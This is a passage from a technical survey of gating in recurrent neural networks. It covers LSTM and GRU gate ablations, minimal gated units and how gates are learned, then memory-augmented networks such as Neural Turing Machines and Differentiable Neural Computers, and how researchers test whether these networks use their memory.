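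Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, removed the same gates and trained the networks on other tasks. In one, the network read an arithmetic problem such as 3369 − 13994433, with random letters scattered among the digits, and produced the answer digit by digit. In another, it predicted the next character of nested XML tags with random names. The name in a closing tag can be predicted because it repeats the name in the opening tag, but the opening name can't be, so even a perfect network would score far below 100 percent. They also trained networks to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They measured performance on this task by perplexity, which is lower when the network gives the correct word a higher probability.

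| Network | Arithmetic, accuracy | XML, accuracy | Penn Treebank, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 81.4 |
| LSTM, forget-gate bias starting at 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 79.8 |
| LSTM without output gate | 86.7% | 42.1% | 82.3 |
| LSTM without input gate | 75.1% | 41.4% | 85.1 |
| LSTM without forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 100.8 |
| Simple tanh network | 29.5% | 32.1% | 97.7 |

Without its forget gate, the LSTM did no better than the simple network on any of the three tasks. Jozefowicz and colleagues nevertheless described this gate as relatively unimportant for language modelling, which fits their smaller networks, where next-word accuracy hardly changed. In the larger networks, whose perplexities appear in the table, removing the gate made performance substantially worse.

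The damage from fixing the forget gate at 1 shows the importance of erasing old content rather than protecting it. A cell with its gate fixed this way can't clear old content, and Jozefowicz and colleagues carried the network's state over from each 35-step segment of the data to the next. The input gate is mainly responsible for protecting stored content from new input. Removing it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on the arithmetic task, which included distractors, but by only about one point on XML.

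### Keeping only the forget gate

If the forget gate matters most, it might be enough alone. *Minimal Gated Unit for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) proposed a simplified GRU with a single gate for this reason. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, did the same with the LSTM. In their network, which they called JANET, the update is

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = c_t.$$

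This is a GRU without its reset gate. One gate controls both writing and keeping, and no gate controls reading. In practice they shifted the second factor slightly, so that a cell writes a little more than it forgets.

JANET classified images of handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time, with 99.0 percent accuracy, compared with 98.5 percent for the LSTM. With the pixels scrambled, the figures were 92.5 and 91.0, and on heartbeat recordings they were 89.4 and 87.4. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby still expected the LSTM to do better at predicting the next word, where every input carries information and the network has to respond at every step.

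They owed much of this success to the starting values of the biases, which they took from Tallec and Ollivier (2018). The idea begins with a unit that has no gate and updates at a fixed rate $\alpha$:

$$h_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha)\, h_t + \alpha \tanh(W x_t + U h_t + b).$$

Such a unit forgets over roughly $1/\alpha$ steps. If a recording is played to it at half speed, each step covers half as much of the event, so the unit needs half the rate to be in the same state at the same point. If the speed varies during the recording, the rate has to change from step to step, and the network has to compute it from the data, which makes it a gate. According to *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025), Tallec and Ollivier proved that a mechanism like gating follows from requiring a network to cope with such changes of speed. On this account, a gate sets how fast a unit updates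 its state, and a rate of zero protects what the unit has stored.

By the same argument, a forget gate should start near $1 - 1/T$ to remember for about $T$ steps. Tallec and Ollivier therefore drew each unit's initial bias from a range, so that units start with different time scales. For the digit images, which have 784 pixels each, the slowest units start with a gate of 0.9987 and retain about 97 percent of their content over 20 blank pixels. A unit with the usual starting bias of 1 retains about 4 percent over 10 blank pixels.

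The choice of starting biases can determine whether a network learns a long dependency. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby trained networks to repeat ten symbols after a delay of 500 steps. An ordinary LSTM did no better than a baseline that guesses without memory. The same LSTM with the new starting biases did better, and JANET did best. The two LSTMs had identical gates, so a network that fails to learn a long dependency does not necessarily have a flawed design.

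### The cell state as a weighted sum

In these studies, the candidate seems to supply the memory's content, and the gates seem secondary. The candidate has the same form as a simple tanh network, because it combines the current input with the previous hidden state. In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) asked whether the gates or the candidate contributes more.

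They started by unrolling the update of the cell state. Substituting $c_{t-1} = f_{t-1} \odot c_{t-2} + i_{t-1} \odot \tilde{c}_{t-1}$ into the equation for $c_t$, then doing the same for $c_{t-2}$ and so on back to the start, gives

$$c_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t} w_j^t \odot \tilde{c}_j, \qquad w_j^t = i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k.$$

The cell state is a weighted sum of all past candidates. Each candidate's weight is the input gate's value at the step it arrived, multiplied by the forget gate's value at every step since. In the earlier hand-worked cell with one distractor, the relevant signal has a weight of $1 \times 0.99^{50} = 0.605$ at step 50, and the distractor has a weight of $0.01 \times 0.99^{49} = 0.006$. Their values are 1 and −1, so the sum is 0.599, as before.

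Levy and colleagues then removed parts of the LSTM and retrained it on language modelling, question answering, grammatical parsing and English-to-German translation. In one version, the candidate was a linear function of the current input alone, $\tilde{c}_t = W_c x_t$, while the gates still depended on the previous hidden state. In another, the gates didn't depend on the previous hidden state either. Levy and colleagues kept settings that other researchers had tuned for the full LSTM, which put the simpler versions at a disadvantage.

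| Version | Language modelling, perplexity (lower is better) | Question answering, F1 | Parsing, labelled score | Translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 78.8 | 77.5 | 88.1 | 38.2 |
| Candidate from current input only | 76.0 | 78.2 | 88.5 | 37.8 |
| The same, without output gate | 78.5 | 77.2 | 88.3 | 38.4 |
| Candidate and gates from current input only | 82.9 | 76.6 | 88.0 | 37.0 |
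| No gates or memory cell (simple tanh network) | 126.1 | 73.3 | 84.6 | 26.5 |

Removing context from the candidate barely reduced performance, and in several cases the network improved. This is hard to explain if gates merely protect the results of a computation done in the candidate. In the second version, a given input always produces the same candidate, whatever came before it, so context can affect the cell state only through the weights the gates assign. To predict "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the network has to rely on "keys" more than on "cabinet", although both are nouns and "cabinet" is closer. Because the candidate for "cabinet" is the same here as in a sentence where "cabinet" is the subject, the gates must weight it differently in the two sentences. Working out that weight is part of analysing the sentence, so the gates in this network compute something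 about language as well as preserving stored content.

When the gates also depended only on the current input, performance fell modestly, and in parsing the drop was within the normal variation between training runs. One reason may be that context still affects the weights. The weight of "keys" includes the forget gates at "to", "the" and "cabinet", so later words can still reduce it, but earlier words can't influence whether the network stores "keys".

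Levy and colleagues plotted the size of the weights for each pair of words in simplified networks. The same architecture had learned to retain different words for different tasks. The language model soon discarded common function words but kept rare words that indicate the topic over very long distances. The parser kept function words that help to determine the syntax, and often kept the main word of a phrase until the phrase ended.

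Two features of the experiment limit the conclusion. First, the parser and the translation system stacked several LSTM layers that read in both directions. Only the first layer receives single words. The inputs to higher layers already contain information from the rest of the sentence, so "current input only" is a weaker restriction there. Second, the simple tanh network in the last row of the table lacks both the gates and the additive path from one cell state to the next, and Levy and colleagues concluded that this path was the most important element of the LSTM.

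### Gates computed from the current input alone

If every gate and candidate state depends only on the input, and not on the previous state, a computer can calculate them for all steps at once and combine them in parallel, which speeds up training. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, simplified the GRU and the LSTM in this way and called the results minGRU and minLSTM. On sequences of 512 steps, a training step for minGRU was 175 times faster than for an ordinary GRU. In an earlier search by Jozefowicz and colleagues of more than 10,000 architectures, one of the three best had an update gate that depended only on the current input.

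Feng and colleagues tested their networks on selective copying, in which a network must memorise certain symbols and skip the irrelevant ones between them. A single layer of minGRU reached 37.0 percent accuracy, two layers 96.8 and three layers 99.5. The figures for minLSTM were 37.6, 85.7 and 96.0. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to context, because the gates in the second layer receive the output of the first, which depends on earlier inputs. But a second layer also adds units and another stage of processing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context on the gates.

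In *Where Should a Gate Look?*, Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison, between networks that had the same recurrence but whose gates depended on the input, the state or both. On selective copying, input-dependent gates did better than state-dependent ones, since whether to store a symbol depends mostly on the symbol itself. State-dependent gates did better on a task in which a trigger symbol appears twice and the network has to recall the symbol that followed it the first time. The network should store that symbol when it follows the trigger but not when it appears elsewhere, and a gate that depends only on the current symbol must treat both cases alike. Zattra and colleagues proved that a single input-gated unit can't solve this task, even with three symbols and sequences of length five, if the unit's memory fades over time. A single state-gated unit can solve it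 for any number of symbols and any length. A network whose gates used both the input and the state performed best overall.

A numerical example shows how the state-gated unit manages this. Its rule is

$$x_t = (1 - g_t)\, x_{t-1} + g_t\, u_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(x_{t-1}),$$

where $u_t$ is a number that stands for the current symbol. Let the unit start at −5, let the trigger be 10,000, and let the other symbols be −20, −21 and so on. At −5 the gate is at 0.0067, nearly shut, but the trigger is so large that it still pushes the state up to about 62. The gate is now fully open, and the next symbol, say −20, replaces the state completely. At −20 the gate is at about two billionths, so nothing that follows makes any difference, and even the second trigger moves the state by only 0.00002. The final state is −20, the right answer.

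In this unit, one number both stores the content and controls the gate. A search for separate content-holding and gate-controlling units would find none, even though the unit writes, protects and stores correctly. The proof shows that such a solution exists, but not that training would find it or that it would work at the limited precision of real hardware.

Networks with input-only gates cannot perform some other tasks, however many units they have. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) considered the task of reading a series of swaps among five balls and reporting where one of them ends up. Assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, they proved that no network with a fixed number of layers can do this at every sequence length if each layer only scales every unit by a factor computed from the input. In their experiments, a simple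 recurrent network learned the task with one layer. The limit disappears if the input instead selects a full matrix that mixes the units.

### How a network learns its gates

A gate near 1 lets an error signal travel far back in time, which is the usual explanation for why gated networks learn long dependencies. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, argue that this explanation is circular, because the gates must learn to be near 1 from an error signal that has travelled the same distance. Their title borrows a term that critics of the central executive had used.

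Their derivation uses a GRU in which $z_t$ is the share of the old state that the unit keeps:

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t.$$

Let $L$ be the error at the final step $T$, and let $\delta_t = \partial L / \partial h_t$ be the error signal that arrives at the state of step $t$. The signal for the gate at that step is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \delta_t \odot (h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t).$$

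The bracket is the difference between keeping the old state and writing the new one, and $\delta_t$ measures how much that difference matters for the final error. But $\delta_t$ has to come back from the end of the sequence through every later step. In minGRU, where a state affects the next one only through the gate, this gives

$$\delta_t = \delta_T \odot \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} z_k.$$

If all the gates start at 0.5, the training signal for a gate 99 steps before the end shrinks by a factor of about $10^{30}$. If the later gates were already at 0.99, more than a third of it would remain. An early gate can therefore learn to keep information only once the later gates keep it. In an ordinary GRU or LSTM, the factor at each step is a matrix that also includes how the old state affects the gates and the candidate, but the product of these matrices can shrink in the same way.

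All positions in a sequence share the same gate weights, so what the gates learn at one position applies at every other. The gates can therefore learn from sequences whose relevant inputs lie close to the end, where the error signal has only a short way to travel. Fan and colleagues tested this with a task they call temporal XOR. Each sequence contains two informative symbols among filler. Both symbols come from the same pair, either 0 and 1 or 2 and 3, and the network has to report which pair it is and whether the symbols are equal. The informative symbols stand at the two ends of the sequence in hard samples and within the last ten positions in easy ones. Because the final symbol of a hard sample identifies the pair, a network with no long-term memory can still reach 50 percent accuracy by guessing whether the symbols are equal.

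GRUs and LSTMs with ten units, trained only on hard samples, learned short sequences but fell to about 50 percent on long ones. When 20 percent of the training samples were easy, they stayed at roughly 90 percent or above at every length, although all the test samples were hard. A simple tanh network remained near 50 percent on long sequences even with easy training samples and 24 units.

Part of this benefit carried over from one pair of symbols to the other. Fan and colleagues made 40 percent of the samples with 2 and 3 easy and left every sample with 0 and 1 hard. On longer sequences, GRUs and LSTMs reached about 70 to 85 percent on 0 and 1, compared with more than 90 percent on 2 and 3. Both kinds of sample contain the same filler, so a network that learns to hold its state through the filler for one pair can do so for the other. It still has to learn which symbols to write, and for 0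 and 1 it had only distant examples. In support of this explanation, the benefit shrank when the easy symbols had to lie very close together at the end, presumably because there was too little filler between them to learn to ignore.

In a two-label version of the task, minGRU and minLSTM also fell towards chance when all the training samples were hard. With 40 percent easy samples, they scored 100 percent in every run at every length, while the LSTM reached 100 percent up to length 80 and about 85 to 95 percent beyond that. Two newer recurrent designs, Mamba and xLSTM, averaged above 80 percent even with only hard samples, though some runs failed. Fan and colleagues could not explain this advantage.

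Starting values may account for some of the problem. In their GRUs, LSTMs and minimal versions, the gate biases started close to zero, which put the gates near 0.5, a start that Jozefowicz and colleagues had warned against. Their Mamba networks started with small time steps, which preserve most of the state from one step to the next. The 1997 LSTM, whose cells kept their content by design, learned lags of 1,000 steps without short examples. Easy samples are therefore one way to get the gates close to 1, and a suitable bias may be another. Training on hard samples with Tallec and Ollivier's biases would show how much of the problem remains.

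Fan and colleagues also recorded gates during training, in single runs with sequences of 100 symbols. In a GRU that learned the task, the gates came to keep more of the state at filler symbols and less at both informative symbols. In one that failed, gate values did not differ clearly between the two kinds of symbol. The error signal at early positions peaked at around $10^{-12}$ in the failed run and between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ in the successful one. This is the expected pattern, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't isolate causes, and suggest intervening on the learned gates. Stronger early signals could be a result of successful learning as well as a cause. The gate values were also averaged over all ten units, so a few units may have done most of the gating.

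### What retraining leaves open

A network that trains without a part can find another way to do the part's work. Zakovskis, Draguns and colleagues (2021), in *Gates are not what you need in RNNs*, designed a recurrent unit with no gates at all. It updates its state by

$$h_t = \sigma(S) \odot h_{t-1} + Z \odot c_t,$$

where $S$ and $Z$ are learned but stay constant once training ends, and a small network computes $c_t$ from the current input and the previous state. It outperformed both the GRU and the LSTM on 10 of 11 benchmarks in music, text and image classification. The margin over a well-tuned LSTM may be smaller than it looks, since theirs had a perplexity of 140 on the Penn Treebank, while Jozefowicz and colleagues had reached 81 with theirs.

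If this network has to hold a value while distractors arrive, its multipliers can't help, because they never change. The small network must instead learn to produce a $c_t$ that preserves the stored value when the input is irrelevant. This would still be gating, in the sense of controlled access to memory, but it would happen inside the computation of the content, without an equation of its own. The result shows that a network can do well without gates in its design, but benchmark scores can't show whether it has learned to gate anyway.

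The same reasoning applies to the gates that seemed dispensable in an LSTM. Without output gates, the arithmetic score fell by only 2.5 points, but that network had learned all its weights with the cells permanently visible. In an LSTM trained with output gates, other units may rely on a cell staying hidden until its content is needed, so forcing all the gates open could do far more damage. Conversely, a forget gate that carries the error signal back through time early in training may end up almost constant, and replacing it with its average value in the finished network would then change very little. Finding out what a particular trained network uses requires disabling parts of that network, because retraining measures what a network needs in order to learn a task.

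Retraining without one kind of gate also can't show which units' gates matter, because it removes that kind from every unit at once. Removing the input gates cut the arithmetic score to 75 percent, but the full network might have relied on the input gates of all its units or of only a few.

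## Networks with a separate memory, from Neural Turing Machines onward

In an LSTM, every unit stores a value and also sends signals to the gates of the whole layer. A Neural Turing Machine (NTM) keeps its long-term storage in a separate table of numbers that a neural network reads and writes. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) compares the table to a computer's RAM and the network, called the controller, to its processor. Researchers can record every read and write, so they don't have to search a layer of identical units for the store. However, training determines whether the network relies on the table.

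### One step of a Neural Turing Machine

The memory is a matrix $M_t$ whose rows, called locations, each hold a vector. At each step, the controller receives the current input and the vector it read at the previous step. It then computes the settings for one or more read heads and write heads. Each head has a weighting $w_t$, which gives every location a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. A read returns the weighted average of all locations:

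$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, M_t(i).$$

A weight of 1 on one location returns its content exactly, while weights spread over several locations return a blend of their contents. Blending lets gradient descent train the heads, because a small change in the weights makes a small change in the output.

Writing consists of an erase followed by an add, which Graves and colleagues modelled on the forget and input gates of the LSTM. The controller supplies an erase vector $e_t$, with elements between 0 and 1, and an add vector $a_t$:

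$$\tilde{M}_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i) \odot (1 - w_t(i)\, e_t), \qquad M_t(i) = \tilde{M}_t(i) + w_t(i)\, a_t.$$

Suppose a memory has three locations of two numbers each, and a write should replace the first number at location 1 with −1 and leave the second unchanged. The erase vector is (1, 0), the add vector is (−1, 0), and the weighting is slightly blurred, at (0.9, 0.1, 0).

| Location | Write weight | Before | After the erase | After the add |
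|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.08, 0.3) | (−0.82, 0.3) |
| 2 | 0.1 | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.54, 0.9) | (0.44, 0.9) |
| 3 | 0 | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.5) |

The blur leaves location 1 short of its target and partly overwrites location 2. If 20 such writes each gave location 2 a weight of 0.1, about 12 percent of its original first number would remain. Location 3 loses nothing, however many writes go elsewhere. Unlike an LSTM cell, an NTM location keeps its value by default.

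When every element of the erase vector is 1, the two equations combine into

$$M_t(i) = (1 - w_t(i))\, M_{t-1}(i) + w_t(i)\, a_t.$$

This update has the same form as that of a stripe in PBWM, with the write weight in place of the Go signal. Graves and colleagues named PBWM, by Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, as the working memory model closest to theirs. They thought it could store only fairly simple items because it lacked a sophisticated way of addressing memory.

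An NTM head can find a location by content or by position. To search by content, the controller produces a key $k_t$, and the head compares it with every location:

$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(j)])}.$$

Here $K$ is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A larger $\beta_t$ concentrates the weight on the best match. To move by position, the head shifts its previous weighting by some number of places. An interpolation gate blends the content weighting with the previous one before the shift, so a head can also jump to a matching location and then step to its neighbour.

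Shifts can spread the weighting over neighbouring places. If each shift puts 0.8 of the weight on the intended place and 0.1 on either side, the largest weight falls to about 0.2 after 20 shifts. The head therefore sharpens its weighting by raising every weight to a power of at least 1 and rescaling. Squaring the weights after one shift raises the 0.8 to 0.97.

This design separates storage from control, but the controller still handles both content and control. It produces the keys, gates, erase vectors and add vectors from the same activity. As with an LSTM layer, it is an open question whether some controller units carry the item while others set the gates.

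### What the memory traces showed

In the copy task, a network read between 1 and 20 random vectors of eight bits each, followed by a marker, and then had to reproduce them without further input. The NTM learned this much faster than an LSTM. With a feedforward controller, which carries no state of its own from step to step, the NTM had only about 17,000 weights, compared with about 1.35 million for the LSTM. Graves and colleagues then tested longer sequences without retraining. The NTM copied 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes, while the LSTM's copies rapidly got worse beyond 20. At 120 vectors, the NTM duplicated one vector, which shifted all the later ones. A head that slipped by one location would cause this kind of error.

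The traces showed that the write head focused on one location at a time during the input and moved one place per step. During the output, the read head visited the same locations in the same order, and the vectors it read matched those the network had added to memory. Graves and colleagues inferred that the NTM writes each vector and moves on by one, returns to the start when it reaches the marker, then reads and moves on by one until the end. It returns to the start by searching by content and takes each step with a shift.

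In associative recall, a harder task, the network reads a list of items, sees one of them again and must produce the item that came next. Each item was three six-bit vectors, and training lists had two to six items. The NTM came close to zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not reached zero after a million. With a feedforward controller, the NTM was nearly perfect on lists of up to 12 items.

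In this task the network also wrote to memory at the markers between items, and wrote something different each time. Graves and colleagues concluded that it was storing a compressed summary of the item that had just ended. When the query arrived, the controller recomputed the summary, searched for it by content and shifted the read head one place, to the first vector of the next item.

Location can also carry information. In a sorting task, the NTM received vectors with priorities and had to output them in priority order. A linear function of the priority closely predicted where the network wrote each vector, and the network then read the locations in order. The write weighting controlled access to memory and also stored the vector's rank, so it was not purely a gating signal.

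Graves and colleagues inferred all of these programs by observation and didn't alter a trace to test them. The closest they came to a test was by accident, in a task where the network predicted the next bit from the previous five. The network seemed to keep a tally for each five-bit pattern at its own location. At one clearly wrong prediction, the pattern was 01101, but the network appeared to have used the location for 01111. The coincidence of the wrong location and the wrong prediction supports the inferred program, although one fault in the controller could have caused both errors.

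Swapping memory contents would be a simple, direct test of whether the network retrieves items from its external memory. In the copy task, swapping the contents of two locations after the input phase should swap two vectors in the output. In associative recall, swapping the summaries of items 2 and 4 should make a query with item 2 return item 5 instead of item 3. A network whose LSTM controller kept its own copy of the items could produce much the same traces but fail both tests.

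### The gates of the Differentiable Neural Computer

The NTM has no safeguard against writing over a location that is still in use, and no way of marking a location as free. It also loses the order of its writes when the write head jumps. To address these problems, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, introduced the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC). Its write weighting is

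$$w^w_t = g^w_t\,[\,g^a_t\, a_t + (1 - g^a_t)\, c^w_t\,],$$

where $a_t$ now stands for a weighting over unused locations and $c^w_t$ for a weighting found by content. The allocation gate $g^a_t$ chooses between a fresh location and an existing one. The write gate $g^w_t$ scales the whole write, and at 0 it protects the entire memory. An NTM's write weights always add up to 1, so it can leave its memory unchanged only by setting its erase and add vectors to zero or by writing somewhere harmless.

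To find unused locations, the DNC keeps a usage value between 0 and 1 for each one. With a single read head, whose weighting is $w^r$, the usage of location $i$ is

$$u_t(i) = \big(u_{t-1}(i) + w^w_{t-1}(i) - u_{t-1}(i)\, w^w_{t-1}(i)\big)\,\big(1 - f_t\, w^r_{t-1}(i)\big).$$

A full write raises a location's usage to 1. If the head then reads that location with a weight of 1 and the free gate $f_t$ is 1, the usage falls to 0 and the network can allocate the location again. If the free gate is 0, the location remains reserved. A link matrix records the order of writes, so a read head can step forwards or backwards through them.

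Graves and colleagues recorded these gates while a DNC copied ten random sequences one after another. The sequences together contained 50 vectors and the memory had only ten locations, so the network had to reuse them. The allocation gate was active while the network wrote and the free gate was active while it read, so both followed the phase of the task, as a gating signal should. The network learned this timing in training, although both gates were part of its design.

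The 2016 paper also reports a rare experiment in which Graves and colleagues changed the memory size of a trained network. The DNC had learned to follow routes through random graphs. It first read a list of connections, each naming two points and the link between them, and then a start point and a series of links to follow. It was trained with 256 memory locations and tested with other numbers of locations and connections. The more connections a graph had, the more locations the network needed to follow routes correctly. This is causal evidence that the network relied on the memory matrix to store the graph, and it suggests that each connection took one location, but it doesn't show which location held which connection.

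Graves and colleagues used write weightings and a probe to find where the network stored information. Given a map of part of the London Underground, the network wrote each connection to its own memory location, and a logistic regression could recover the connection from that location's content. While the network answered a question about a route, one read head followed the write order to retrieve the instructions, and the other searched by content for the stations.

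Graves and colleagues made a stronger claim about a block puzzle, concluding that the network had stored a decision long before acting on it. The network read several goals for rearranging the blocks and later received an instruction to carry out one of them. A probe of the memory locations holding that goal, read just after the network had written them, predicted its first move with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent for guessing from the frequency of each move. But the goal and the starting position of the blocks largely determine a good first move. If the memory held a convenient description of these, a probe might work out the move even if the network had not. A fairer baseline would be a probe given the goal and the board directly, and replacing the stored plan would show whether the network used it.

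### Faults in erasing and searching

The free gate lowers a location's usage but leaves its content in place, where a search by content can still find it. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019) describes how this affects repeated copying. The network has to find the start of each sequence, which it can do by storing a tag with the first vector. When it later searches for the tag, the freed location from an earlier sequence can match as closely as the current one, and the read returns a blend of their contents.

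Csordás and Schmidhuber therefore multiplied both the content and the usage of each location by the factor that contains the free gate. The original DNC failed on a long version of the task, while a version with this change and sharper links between writes solved it perfectly. They suspect that the original DNC solves short versions by using a different tag for each sequence, but found this hard to prove because the keys and write vectors are difficult to interpret.

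The search also has a fault, because cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole stored vector, including the part that the network is trying to retrieve. Suppose there are 16 locations, each holding 16 numbers. One location has a 1 in the first place as a tag, followed by 15 data values of 1 or −1, and the others have 0 in the first place. A key with 1 in the first place and 0 elsewhere has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$ with the tagged location and 0 with the rest. With $\beta_t = 5$, the tagged location receives only 19 percent of the read weight. If the comparison ignores the data, the similarity is 1 and the share rises to 91 percent.

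A larger $\beta_t$ would help in this example, but the similarity also depends on the data stored beside the tag, so a location that matches the tag less well can score highest. Csordás and Schmidhuber added a mask, which the controller computes at each step, to limit the comparison to the relevant elements. In their test, the network stored pairs and had to retrieve the second half of each pair from the first, then the first half from the second. When the direction of the query changed, the network switched to a nearly complementary mask.

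The links between successive writes were faulty too. Each imprecise write blurs them, and following several in a row multiplies the blur. A network with proper erasure but blurred links learned the repeated copy task, but it barely used the links and relied on searching by content. Csordás and Schmidhuber then added a sharpening step, and a network trained with it learned the same task and followed the links through every sequence.

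With masking and proper erasure, the DNC's mean error on bAbI, a set of 20 types of simple question about short stories, fell from 16.9 to 9.5 percent. This shows that the faults these changes fixed mattered for learning, but not how often the original DNC, once trained, retrieved the wrong item.

### When the controller bypasses the memory

In a standard NTM or DNC, the output layer receives both the controller's activity and the vectors read from memory. An LSTM controller can store an item in its own cells and send it straight to the output. A feedforward controller can't, because information from earlier steps can reach it only through the external memory system, which includes the last vectors read and the positions of the heads. Graves and colleagues chose a feedforward controller for a later copying experiment so that the controller could not store the sequences.

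Taguchi and Tsuruoka (2018) measured the effect of the controller on the copy task in *Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*. They trained ten networks of each kind on sequences of up to 20 vectors. In one kind, the LSTM's previous state could guide the heads but not reach the output layer directly.

| Controller | NTM, mean bit error (runs solved) | DNC, mean bit error (runs solved) |
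|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.0% (10 of 10) | 2.8% (9 of 10) |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.0% (9 of 10) | 0.0% (9 of 10) |
| LSTM | 11.0% (3 of 10) | 13.2% (3 of 10) |
| LSTM without direct access from its state to the output | 0.0% (10 of 10) | 3.3% (7 of 10) |

An LSTM with no external memory had an error of 21.8 percent and did not solve the task in any of its ten runs. When NTMs with an ordinary LSTM controller failed, their output was partly right even though the read head did not visit the locations where the network had written. Taguchi and Tsuruoka concluded that the controller was using its own memory. The simple recurrent controller, which has a weaker memory, rarely had this problem.

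A controller's own memory can still help guide the heads. When a Neural Turing Machine had to output the odd-numbered vectors and then the even-numbered ones, it solved the task in one of ten runs with a feedforward controller and in all ten with an LSTM controller that had no direct access to the output.

Blocking the direct route does not guarantee that the matrix stores the items. With a simple recurrent controller modified in the same way, the NTM learned to reverse a sequence in only two runs out of ten, while the unmodified version learned it in eight. In a failed run, the network wrote to several locations at every step but read from only one. Taguchi and Tsuruoka suggest that the controller kept part of the sequence in its own state and passed it to the output through the matrix. The matrix would then be relaying that part of the sequence rather than storing it, despite the many reads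 and writes in the trace.

*Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes* (Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar problem with a version of the NTM in which each location has a fixed, learned address beside its changeable content. With a recurrent controller, the network could end up not using the memory. In some early experiments it used the addresses only as extra weights, not to reach the content. Gulcehre and colleagues discouraged this by adding a training penalty when the read head visited locations that the write head had not.

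*Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (Franke, Niehues and Waibel, 2018) measured how much a DNC depended on its memory by comparing its answers on bAbI with and without the controller's direct contribution to the output. This dependence varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Networks that performed well depended heavily on the memory, while in those that failed to converge it had almost no influence on finding the right answer. Franke and colleagues suggest that the direct route gives the controller a clear training signal from the start, while the memory at first returns only noise.

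Their remedy, bypass dropout, sets a random 10 percent of the controller's direct signals to zero at each step during training. In a DNC without links between writes, it cut the mean error from 17.6 to 9.7 percent. Adding a normalisation step reduced it to 6.3 percent. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because dropout also reduces overfitting, and they had observed overfitting in the failed runs.

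Franke and colleagues found little meaning in the activity of the write, allocation and free gates in the original DNC. In the improved network, the write gate closed for uninformative words such as articles and prepositions, and the allocation gate selected a fresh location for new information and an existing one for additions to stored information. Both networks have the same gates, so recordings from a network that bypasses its memory may be poor evidence of how the architecture can gate information.

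A bypass is less likely when a task exceeds the controller's capacity. In the route-following experiments, an LSTM without external memory reached only 37 percent accuracy on the easiest lesson, while the DNC reached 98.8 percent on the hardest. The DNC's controller was also recurrent, but it could hardly have held the whole graph. A bypass is more likely with a sequence of 20 short vectors, because storing even part of the sequence in the controller reduces the error.

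### Changing the contents after training

Erasing or exchanging memory locations in a trained NTM or DNC would show what information the network gets from them, but published tests of this kind are hard to find. Experiments from 2026 on other systems with a separate memory come closer. *Tell Me What To Learn* uses only retraining, while two other papers replace stored content directly.

*Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) describes a neural memory that follows written instructions about what to retain from a document. In one version, the training error signal could improve only how the network read its memory, not how it wrote to it. The resulting updates no longer favoured the content named in the instructions, and the paper concludes that most of the system's selectivity comes from learning what to write. The result doesn't show where in memory any particular item is stored.

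*Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) sets out a more direct test for video models. The test replaces the stored content as the model reads it, and leaves the query, the memory's earlier history and the model's weights unchanged. The replacement can be a valid memory of the wrong thing, which is a better control than zeros or random numbers because those also change the form of what the model receives. A model might fail on zeros because they are unfamiliar, even if it never used the specific information in its memory.

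*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) applied both erasure and exchange to language-model agents that save notes in files. During a long task, the system replaces the agent's working text with a fresh one, and the agent must continue from its notes. At the first replacement, the experiment split each run into copies with the original notes, blank notes or notes from a different task of the same kind and similar length. Blank notes lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points and the wrong notes by 11.5, and both lowered it in all four test environments. The agents therefore depended on the content of their notes, not just on having notes to read.

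Clearing the working text removed the agent's main alternative to the files. A test of an NTM with an LSTM controller must similarly rule out storage in the controller, but resetting the controller could also erase its record of whether it should be writing or reading. An experimenter could instead use an interchange intervention. After the input phase of the copy task, they would replace the controller's state with the state from a run on a different sequence of the same length, leaving the matrix and heads unchanged. The network should still reproduce the original sequence if the matrix holds the items, but produce the other sequence if the controller holds them. Swapping the matrices instead should give the opposite results.

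## Recording gates and decoding what a network remembers

A researcher can record every gate and cell state of an LSTM while it runs. For a layer of 650 units, this gives 2,600 unlabeled numbers per step. Some researchers have looked for single cells and gates with an obvious pattern, and others have trained probes on the whole state. Both methods leave the network undisturbed, so they can find information that the network never uses.

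### Cells that follow quotation marks and line lengths

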